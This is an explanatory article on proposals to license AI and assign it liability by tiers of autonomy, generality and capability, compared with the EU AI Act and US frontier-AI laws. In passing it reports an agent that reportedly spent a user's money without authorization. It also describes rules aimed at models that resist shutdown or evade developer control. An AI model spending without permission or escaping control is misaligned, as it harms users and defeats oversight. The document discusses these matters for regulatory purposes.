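# Licensing and liability for AI graded by autonomy and generality

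## Licenses, liability and the idea of grading AI by autonomy and generality

Graded regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that the legal burdens on an AI system should grow with how independently it acts and how many kinds of task it can do. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would carry few duties or none. A system that can do most kinds of computer work online, without anyone approving the steps, would carry the heaviest duties. Its developer would need official permission before training or releasing it, and would have to pay for any harm that followed, even if it had been careful.

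In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre sets out one detailed version of this idea. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. He presents the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the institute's position but separate from it. The institute had published a similar scheme a month earlier in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Both texts rely on legal devices much older than AI.

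### Permission beforehand, payment afterwards

Law has two basic ways of dealing with a product or activity that may hurt people. It can act before the harm (*ex ante*), by setting duties, requiring tests or forbidding anyone to start without permission, or after the harm (*ex post*), by making the responsible party pay. A license is a strict form of *ex ante* control. It is permission from a public authority, such as a driver's license, without which the activity is illegal. Payment after harm comes mostly through tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case.

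Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that the threat of a lawsuit can also prevent accidents, since a firm that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them. They argue that the choice between the two approaches depends on the kind of harm. Prevention is more valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, as with a cyberattack on a power grid. But it requires a regulator to guess the harms, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and the rules may be too broad. Waiting lets the law develop from real cases, but people get hurt in the meantime, and some of them cannot afford a lawyer or have losses too small to be worth suing over.

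Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: whether the authorities or the firms know more about the risk, whether firms could pay in full for the harm, how likely they are to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first factor favors liability, because developers generally know far more about their models than any agency does. The second and third favor regulation. If a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI played a part, and so may never sue the developer. And a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the prospect of damages gives it little reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost many times its worth.

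Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, raise both of those problems and conclude that lawmakers should probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They would still keep tort law, as a stopgap until regulation exists and a supplement once it does. Shavell's later model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), supports this combination on general grounds. In the model, regulators know too little and firms sometimes escape paying for harm, so using both tools generally works better than using either alone.

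### What the liability terms mean

Negligence is the default basis for liability. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, causing an injury that the law recognizes. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. AI developers already owe a duty of care to the people they foreseeably endanger, without any new statute.

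Product liability holds a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product. If a new toaster catches fire because of bad wiring, the owner has to prove the defect and the damage, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the doctrine as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. They found that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. A self-driving car therefore fits the doctrine much better than a chat model does.

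Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil's example, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and risky even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite. German and French law also have liability without fault, but Wagner (2012), in *Strict Liability*, cautions that the concepts differ in substance as well as in name, so a drafter cannot simply translate an American clause.

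When several parties are responsible for a harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of them, though only once, as the insurance reference publisher IRMI explains in *joint and several liability*. If two contractors flood a house and one goes bankrupt, the owner can collect the full award from the other. AI systems tend to have several parties behind them: the developer that makes the model, the deployer that puts it to use, and often firms in between that adapt it or connect it to other software. Aguirre wants joint and several liability for AI because a victim may have no way to tell which of them was at fault for an output.

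A safe harbor is a set of conditions set by law. A firm that meets them is judged under the ordinary rule instead of a stricter one. For example, a law might hold shops liable for every sale of alcohol to a minor, but hold a shop that checks identity cards liable only if its clerk was careless. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. The owner of a roller coaster might submit load calculations, test runs and inspection records to show that the chance of a derailment is below a given figure when winds are below a given speed.

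*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an incident in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorization. In a negligence suit, the user would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take a reasonable precaution, and might still lose, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses. Under a strict liability statute that covered such losses, the user would only have to prove the loss and that Operator caused it. If another company had built a shopping service on top of Operator, and liability were joint and several, the user could collect from whichever company was easier to reach.

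### Autonomy, generality and capability

Aguirre grades AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. He takes these three properties from the initials AGI, which he reads as "*autonomous* general intelligence". They normally stand for "artificial general intelligence", meaning roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

Autonomy is how far a system can carry out many-step tasks or real-world actions without a human directing or approving them. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Capability, which Aguirre and the institute call intelligence, is how well it does its tasks compared with human experts.

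| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Low: it returns a structure and stops | Low: one task | High: better than any person at that task |
| Self-driving car | High: it drives with nobody approving each move | Low: it only drives | Varies with the system and the road |
| Chat model without tools | Low: it writes, and a person acts | High | High in strong models, lower in early ones |
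| General-purpose agent that runs code and uses the internet | High | High | High if the model inside it is |

The two 2025 texts rate AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, high on capability but not on autonomy or generality. They list autonomous vehicles as autonomous but narrow, without rating their capability, though Aguirre adds that driving safely takes a good deal of general knowledge about the world. They class GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as general but below expert level, and OpenAI's later o3 as both general and expert. Neither text lists general-purpose agents, but by their tests a model at the level of o3 is high on all three if it has a web browser, the means to run code and a goal to pursue.

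The line between a chat model and an agent is therefore thin, and where it falls depends on the wording of the definition. The Future of Life Institute calls a system strongly autonomous if it "is able to" perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight. Aguirre's version adds "or can easily be made to". Under his wording, a chat model that an outsider could connect to a browser in an afternoon may already count as autonomous, even if its developer ships it without tools.

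Both texts use the name Tool AI for the AI that should remain on the market once the dangerous combination is excluded. Roughly, this is AI that does not have all three properties to a high degree, or whose developer can show that it stays under human control. Aguirre does not claim that tools are harmless. He compares them to a chainsaw, and systems with the dangerous combination to a pet tiger.

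### The argument for grading

The case for grading AI this way starts from the claim that systems high in autonomy, generality and capability are the hardest to control. Narrow AI behaves much like ordinary software. A chess program may make a surprising move, but it will only play chess. General systems can do kinds of things that nobody expected. GPT-4 was trained to produce accurate text, but it also picked up abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Autonomy removes the person who might have stopped an unexpected action. High capability makes actions more consequential and harder to predict, just as predicting a strong chess player's moves takes a player of equal strength.

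Each of those steps is plausible, but they rest on reasoning about how the systems work, and accident records comparing different combinations of properties would be stronger support. Aguirre concedes two problems in his notes. The first is that an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses should probably sit in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because of what people could do with it. A grading scheme can handle this with a special rule for a few subjects. The second problem is more serious, because the scheme depends on developers being able to build systems that are strong in two of these properties without the third. Pushing any one property very hard tends to raise the others, and a highly general and capable system may be difficult to keep passive.

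The next claim is that most of AI's benefits are available from systems that lack one of the properties. The institute says "almost all", and cites fewer road deaths, better cancer diagnosis and AlphaFold's contribution to drug development. Aguirre notes that training AlphaFold took only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute (arithmetic operations) used to train GPT-4. He admits that some cures would arrive later and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that people can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, whereas a loss of control may be permanent.

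This is the weaker half of the case. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be very useful, but companies hope to sell agents that complete whole tasks for people, as Aguirre himself describes. For a customer who wants the task done, a passive adviser is a poor substitute, and a list of narrow successes does not measure how much value would be lost without agents. The argument from delay also depends on the claim about control, since the losses from waiting are small by comparison only if going ahead is very dangerous.

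Aguirre concludes from these two claims that legal burdens should rise as the properties combine. A system high on all three would face strict, joint and several liability, and its developer would need a safety case to get a license. A system that lacks one property could qualify for a safe harbor, where liability would again depend on negligence. Its duties would be lighter, and systems in the lowest tier would have none. He compares this with the transport of hazardous materials, where American law already imposes strict liability for cargoes such as explosives and gasoline. He aims to influence design, since a company able to build a product as either an agent or a tool would face less liability for the tool. This works only if companies take the prospect of liability seriously enough to redesign their products, and if someone can reliably tell which category a product belongs to.

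The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Aguirre thinks a legislature could clarify liability much sooner, without first writing detailed technical standards. He does not think lawsuits will be enough in the long run, and wants a regulator for large-scale risks. He also wants hard caps on computing power, because his goal is to prevent full AGI until developers can guarantee control over it. A legislator can adopt the grading without sharing that goal, but it helps explain why the rules at the top of the scale are so severe.

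Two other views compete with this one. Advocates of regulating uses argue that harm depends on context, since the same model can draft a phishing email or an honest advertisement. They would place duties on the firms that know what a system is doing in a particular hospital or bank. Others would rely on ordinary liability alone, arguing that existing tort law is flexible enough to adapt to AI case by case, which is how Curl and Rozenshtein summarize the legal scholar Anat Lior's account. In a separate article, Ramakrishnan argues that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, which society depends heavily on them to find. This concern applies to both the liability-only view and Aguirre's.

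### The decisions a drafter has to take

Someone writing a graded regime faces these choices, roughly in this order:

1. Where to draw the lines between risk tiers, the classes of system that share the same legal duties, and who measures a system against them.
2. Whether those tiers should replace the categories in existing laws, which sort AI by its use or by training compute, or sit alongside them.
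3. What to copy from the rules for self-driving vehicles and drones.
4. Which conditions should open a safe harbor to narrow, passive or weak tools.
5. Whether courts could impose strict liability under tort law as it stands, or a legislature has to do it.
6. What a strict liability statute should say about who pays, and for which harms.
7. How to make sure that a liable firm has the money, since some firms are "judgment-proof": their assets and insurance are smaller than the harm.
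8. Whether the rules would move firms from building agents to building tools, or only raise the price of agents.
9. When to require a license: before training, before release, or both.
10. What evidence a regulator should accept in a safety case, and who checks it.

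## Sorting AI systems into tiers

In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed a simple rule for assigning AI systems to tiers. A system's tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of these properties in which it is strong: autonomy, generality and capability. Tier 4 covers any system that uses more computing power than a fixed limit, in training or in operation, regardless of those properties. The institute compares the tiers to the five classes of drugs in American law.

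Aguirre published a revised version a month later. The duties before training are the same in both versions, and the main differences are in what a developer has to show before release.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training (both versions) | Before release, Future of Life Institute | Before release, Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
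| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | National authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level | National authorities approve a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits with red-teaming |
| 3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | National authorities certify a formal proof of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk and meets the same specifications, plus alignment with human values |
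| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | Same ban | Same ban |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Developers owe the training duties to the authority in their own country and the release duties to the authorities of every country where people can use the system, so a chatbot open to the whole internet would need many approvals.

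### What Aguirre changed

The largest change is at Tier 3. The Future of Life Institute wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, including that it will never resist being turned off. Aguirre likes such proofs, but he writes that today they work for quite short programs and simple properties. Large neural networks are neither short nor simple, so the February version of Tier 3 amounts to a ban until such proofs are possible for systems of that kind. His own version asks for a safety case, which a developer could at least attempt. He also adds alignment with human values to the specifications, which is awkward because he stresses how hard it is to tell from the outside what a system's goals and values are.

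In February, every Tier 1 system needed a government audit. In March, the Tier 1 duties became lighter and depended on "risk and use", and the compulsory audits moved up to Tier 2.

Aguirre's broader test of autonomy, which includes systems that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, moves more products between tiers than any of his other edits. A smaller edit would confuse a court because it applies Tier 4 to any model that "also exceeds" a compute limit, and a lawyer could argue that "also" limits the Tier 4 ban to models already in Tier 3. Elsewhere in the essay he proposes a hard cap for all systems, so a drafter should delete "also".

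### Counting the strong properties

A regulator who applies the scheme takes four steps:

1. Decide whether each property is strong. For capability, that means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. The tests for autonomy and generality have no such yardstick.
2. Count the strong properties.
3. Compare the system's training compute and operating speed with the two caps.
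4. Read the duties from the table.

The protein-structure predictor is strong only in capability, so it scores one. Aguirre puts GPT-4's training compute at roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of that, or 2×10^20 FLOP, which is one five-millionth of the cap. The predictor is therefore in Tier 1. Its developer has no obligations before training but, in the February version, must have it audited before release.

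| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Self-driving car, worse than an expert driver | Strong | Weak | Weak | 1 |
| Self-driving car, as good as an expert driver | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |
| Chat model without tools, at GPT-4's level | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Chat model without tools, at o3's level | Weak, but strong on Aguirre's test if tools are easy to add | Strong | Strong | 2 or 3 |
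| General-purpose agent with a model below expert level | Strong | Strong | Weak | 2 |
| General-purpose agent with a model at o3's level | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |
| MuZero | Probably weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games. The Future of Life Institute and Aguirre both cite it as an example of strong generality and strong capability, but neither rates its autonomy. The car has two rows because neither text rates its capability.

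Three kinds of product in the table have a count of two: an expert driver, a mediocre general agent, and a chat model that reasons at expert level. They can cause harm in very different ways. The scheme partly accounts for this, because the Tier 2 duty is to bound the risk of major harm, and the argument for that bound will differ from product to product.

### Where the count goes wrong

Some systems end up in too high a tier. A chess program on a phone plays better than any person, so it is strong in capability and belongs in Tier 1. Under the February version, national authorities would have to red-team it in every country where people could download it. Aguirre's "risk and use" wording would let a regulator approve the program with little scrutiny.

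MuZero raises the same difficulty a tier higher. It scores two, like o3, which can answer PhD-level science questions. It might even score three, because it plays whole games with nobody overseeing its moves, and the Future of Life Institute's test counts "many-step tasks" whether or not they matter outside the game. Aguirre refers to "real-world relevant" actions, which excludes MuZero only if the phrase also covers tasks. Placing MuZero in Tier 2 would do little harm, provided that a regulator accepts a very short argument that a game player won't cause a disaster. Placing it in Tier 3 would be absurd, because the developer would need a plan approved before training.

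A deeper flaw is that a self-driving car scores one while it drives badly and two once it drives as well as an expert, so its legal burden rises as it becomes safer. High capability is a fair sign of danger in a general system, but a car's safety depends largely on how well it drives. Drafters could leave capability out of the count for narrow systems whose only serious danger is doing their job badly. They would also have to define an expert driver, since a standard based on ordinary license holders would put the line in a different place from one based on professional chauffeurs.

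Regulators worry more about placing a system in too low a tier. The narrow virology model, which Aguirre would probably move to a higher tier, scores only one under the count, the same as the protein-structure predictor, so its developer would face no requirements before training. An audit before release does little good if thieves have already copied the finished model. A special rule for dangerous subjects would be hard to limit, since a tool that predicts protein shapes is also useful to someone studying a virus.

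Adding tools to a reasoning model can raise its tier. In a chat window, a model like o3 scores two on the Future of Life Institute's test, and its developer only has to register before training. If the model is connected to a browser and a means of running code, it scores three. Tier 3 requires an authority to approve a safety plan before training, but by then the model has already been trained, and the firm that added the tools may never have trained a model.

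Aguirre's wording closes this gap by counting the model as autonomous from the start, but it also moves nearly every expert-level chat model into Tier 3. He writes in the same essay that language models "can be made agents via wrappers", meaning extra software around the model, and he estimates a 90 percent chance that combining known techniques will bring their agency up to human level. Only general models that their developers had deliberately made hard to convert into agents would remain in Tier 2. He suggests limiting a model's ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Nobody has shown that such limits would hold if a customer tried hard to get around them.

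Aguirre's examples don't quite fit his wording, either. He lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, although hobbyists were running it in agent software such as AutoGPT soon after its release. He probably did so because those agents kept failing. Aguirre notes that a system that is 97 percent reliable at each step will complete a 20-step task correctly only about half the time. Whether a system "can" do many-step tasks therefore depends on how many steps there are and how often it has to succeed, and a statute should state both numbers. Without them, the definition would support both a developer who cites the system's failures and a regulator who cites its successes.

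All these cases assume that somebody knows a model's properties when the duties begin. Before training, a developer can only forecast them, and one that expects a single strong property has no duty to tell anybody. Aguirre partly addresses this problem outside the tier table. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and he would require them to register every training run that they estimate will use more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever the resulting model's properties.

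AI systems can change after release, so they may need to be reclassified. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose a rival three-tier scheme that sorts robots and AI agents by how deeply they engage with computing, the physical world, social life and thinking. They give social ties the most weight, so a companion robot would rank above an industrial robot arm. Their ranking is based on a different concern from Aguirre's, but their rule for reclassifying systems would fit his tiers well. A regulator would reassess a system after a major software update, after a set period of use such as 12 months, or when users report significant changes in how people relate to it. That list should also include the connection of new tools, so that it covers the chat model.

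### Finer scales of autonomy

A yes-or-no test of autonomy leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know, and researchers have proposed several graded scales. "Levels of AGI" (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known early one, and it grades performance, generality and autonomy separately. It defines "expert" performance as at least matching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, while both tier proposals lack such a number. Its autonomy levels are no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert, and finally an agent that acts on its own. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Morris and colleagues think that higher autonomy becomes possible as general capability grows.

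In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they treat it as a design choice that need not follow capability. Their five levels describe the user's role:

- Level 1, operator: the user directs every action.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and act together.
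- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the agent comes to the user only for sign-off on particular steps.
- Level 5, observer: the user can only watch.

They illustrate the five levels with one request, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The agent, model and tools are the same at every level, and only the division of work changes.

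A drafter has to choose between these two views, though both are partly true. A weak model can't run a long project alone however its makers package it, but the makers of a strong one can still require a human signature at each step. If autonomy comes with capability, counting both nearly counts the same thing twice, and a developer can do little to lower its tier except build a weaker model. If autonomy is a design choice, a lighter tier for less autonomous products gives developers a reason to build them, which is the purpose of Aguirre's scheme.

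Current measurement practice supports the first view. *Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Some scales also mix autonomy with generality. The survey describes one from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025). Its lowest level is a single automated task, the next is a range of tasks, and the highest is all tasks without oversight. A self-driving car, which does one task without help, would rank near the bottom of this scale. Using the scale in the tier count would therefore count generality twice.

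Businesses have begun to use these levels for their own controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to sort agents that a company builds in-house, with stricter controls at each higher level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written from inside a large enterprise, grades each agent separately on what it can do and how much autonomy the company allows it. The capability scale has five levels, and the upper ones resemble a junior operator, a senior operator and a manager. The capability grade informs the autonomy grade but doesn't determine it.

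Grading a reasoning model with tools twice, once for training and once for release, would work better than either 2025 test. A statute could base the training duties on what the model could do with ordinary tools, since that is what matters if someone steals or modifies it. It could base the release duties on the autonomy the product gives the model. A model like o3 would need an approved plan before training, but its chat version would face lighter release duties than its agent version. Developers would therefore have a reason to sell the chat version, which they lack under Aguirre's single test.

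If lawmakers keep a single line on the five-role scale, the sensible place for it is between consultant and approver. Having a person approve actions formally counts as oversight, but a developer could lower its system's tier by adding a confirmation button that people press without reading. None of these scales is based on accident data, so where to draw the line is a matter of judgment. Car regulators have long used a similar scale for driving automation.

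### The compute caps

Tier 4's threshold of 10^27 operations seems easier to apply than the word "strong", but it still requires rules for what to count. Aguirre counts the computation used for data preparation, the main training run and later fine-tuning. For a distilled model, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, he adds the computation used to train the larger model, so a phone-sized model could exceed the cap. He excludes trial models that humans discard. He measures computation in 16-bit operations because the speed of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten with the precision of the arithmetic and the design of the chip.

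When he wrote, no developer had used as much as 10^27 FLOP, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, none has since. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, half the cap. Epoch also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the record doubles in about five months, so Grok 4's successors should have passed the cap around the end of 2025, but no known model has.

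Part of the reason is that size stopped being the best way to improve a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and describes heavy spending on more efficient training methods. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under a tenth of the cap, and often much less. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked this claim.

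The statement also casts doubt on outside estimates. Epoch AI had projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This method works only while better models reliably use more compute, which is no longer the case when developers train more efficiently. A regulator could not rely on such estimates to enforce a cap and would need the developers' records.

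In a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's biggest models having used more compute. He guesses that the next one, whose training the company put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the ban would stop that run, but it would not affect the smaller models that are already advancing the frontier.

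Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition at a given quality needs 2.5 times less compute each year, and acknowledges that a compute limit would not be useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same path. On that assumption, a developer at the end of 2026 could do with about 2×10^26 FLOP what took 10^27 in March 2025. He proposes letting an international agency lower the cap as methods improve. The cap would then have to be renegotiated repeatedly, and each cut would outlaw training runs that companies had already planned. Enacted laws mostly use compute as a threshold for extra duties, not as a cap.

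In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese site IT之家, reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had the better loss, but o3 scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Total compute as Aguirre defines it includes reinforcement learning, so it is the better measure on that point.

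The cap on operation, 10^20 FLOP per second, is meant to limit how fast a system can work. Aguirre roughly equates it to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of a puzzle test that a competent person answers in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that person's speed would take about 10^20 FLOP per second, the same as the cap. For ordinary text, he estimates that matching human speed takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

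For a model that runs steadily, his definition approximates the rate by the speed of the whole cluster running it. A popular chatbot could then hit the cap because it has millions of customers, even though each conversation uses very little compute. A drafter should instead apply the cap to the compute used for one answer, or by one group of agents working together.

Chip speed is also only a rough measure of how much work a system can do per second. Epoch's estimates, summarized in the Russian site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), show the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Memory and the links between chips account for much of the difference. The 4.6-fold figure comes from a model of the hardware, and in a test with one AI model,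 a leading chip reached only about half its predicted throughput. Even so, a fixed cap in FLOP per second would allow more agent work each year.

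## Comparing autonomy tiers with the use and compute tiers of existing laws

The AI laws of the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois grade AI by what people use it for, by how much computing went into training it, or by both, rather than by how many strong properties a system has. Autonomy and generality appear in these laws mostly in definitions and lists of factors.

A law that grades AI by use regulates a program that scores job applicants because the program affects who gets work. A law that grades by compute does not cover the program unless its underlying model was trained with a very large amount of compute. Under the autonomy-generality tiers, the program's class depends on whether it rejects people without a recruiter's approval, what else it can do, and how well it performs compared with an expert recruiter.

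### Use, compute and properties as triggers

A regulator can learn the use of a narrow product very early, since a firm that builds a scoring program knows from the start what it is for. With a general model, nobody knows the use until a customer picks one. Use is also easy to game, because a law may rely on the maker's own description. The EU's AI Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", which the maker states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes certifying AI by statistical tests, repeats a legal scholar's complaint that the Act's categories are rigid and that makers largely certify themselves.

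Lists of uses also go out of date. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London that Microsoft helped to fund, gives deepfakes as an example. Tools that generate harmful images at scale do not fit neatly into the Act's high-risk categories, so its heaviest duties do not apply to them. The study also finds the Act too broad in places, because a procedure that suits credit scoring in a bank may not suit content moderation on a social network.

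Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which is its main advantage. It is also hard to fake, because a large training run leaves bills and data center records. But compute is only a rough sign of danger, and a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. Growing budgets push more models over it, including ones nobody considers dangerous, while more efficient training lets capable models stay under it. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold in every American law described here.

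Properties come closest to what worries Aguirre, and they should go out of date most slowly. The ability to do a week of office work without supervision means the same thing whatever chips the developer used. But nobody can measure a property until there is a model to test, and the result depends on the test. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which slightly rewording a prompt, without changing its meaning, switched leading language models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Those experiments measured refusals, but autonomy test results would probably be at least as unstable, since a developer could lower the score by testing a model with few tools or little time.

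These weaknesses suggest using the three measures for different purposes. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers to watch before training, a finished model's properties to set its developer's duties, and the model's use to set the duties of whoever deploys it. The EU has partly adopted this arrangement.

### The EU AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four classes by use:

- **Prohibited.** Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and building face databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet.
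- **High-risk.** A system enters this class in one of two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under listed EU laws, such as those on medical devices. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Some systems in these areas escape, for instance if they do only a narrow procedural task.
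- **Transparency.** Chatbots must let people know that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of generative tools must mark the output as artificial.
- **Minimal.** Everything else carries almost no duties under the Act.

High-risk systems will need a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), human oversight and extensive documentation before they go on the market. An amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. The Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

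Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act defines such a model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. All developers of these models must provide some documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

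The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

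Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it does so:

- the number of parameters, the numerical settings that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- capabilities, including how many tasks the model does without extra training, how well it adapts to new ones, its autonomy, its ability to scale and the tools it can use
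- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Most elements of Aguirre's scheme are therefore already in EU law. Annex XIII even mentions tools, which make the tier count difficult for chat models. But it assigns no weights to its criteria and, apart from the figure for business users, sets no numerical thresholds. A developer can tell from its own records whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP, but not whether its model is autonomous enough for the Commission to designate it.

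When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to weigh, among other factors, how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so it could not add a general category for autonomous agents.

### The American state laws and the federal bills

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks. It therefore applies only to general models, but it does not grade how general they are.

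California then divides developers by size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

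New York and Illinois closely follow this pattern, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. Both states give developers 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with 15 days and $1 million in California. Illinois also requires outside audits. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and by July a congressional summary listed it among the state statutes.

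*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a federal bill built on the same model. The bill covers catastrophic risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a mass-casualty or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime "without meaningful human oversight", or evades the control of its developer or user. California's definition has nearly the same parts. Autonomy therefore helps determine which disasters developers must plan for, though compute determines which developers have to do so.

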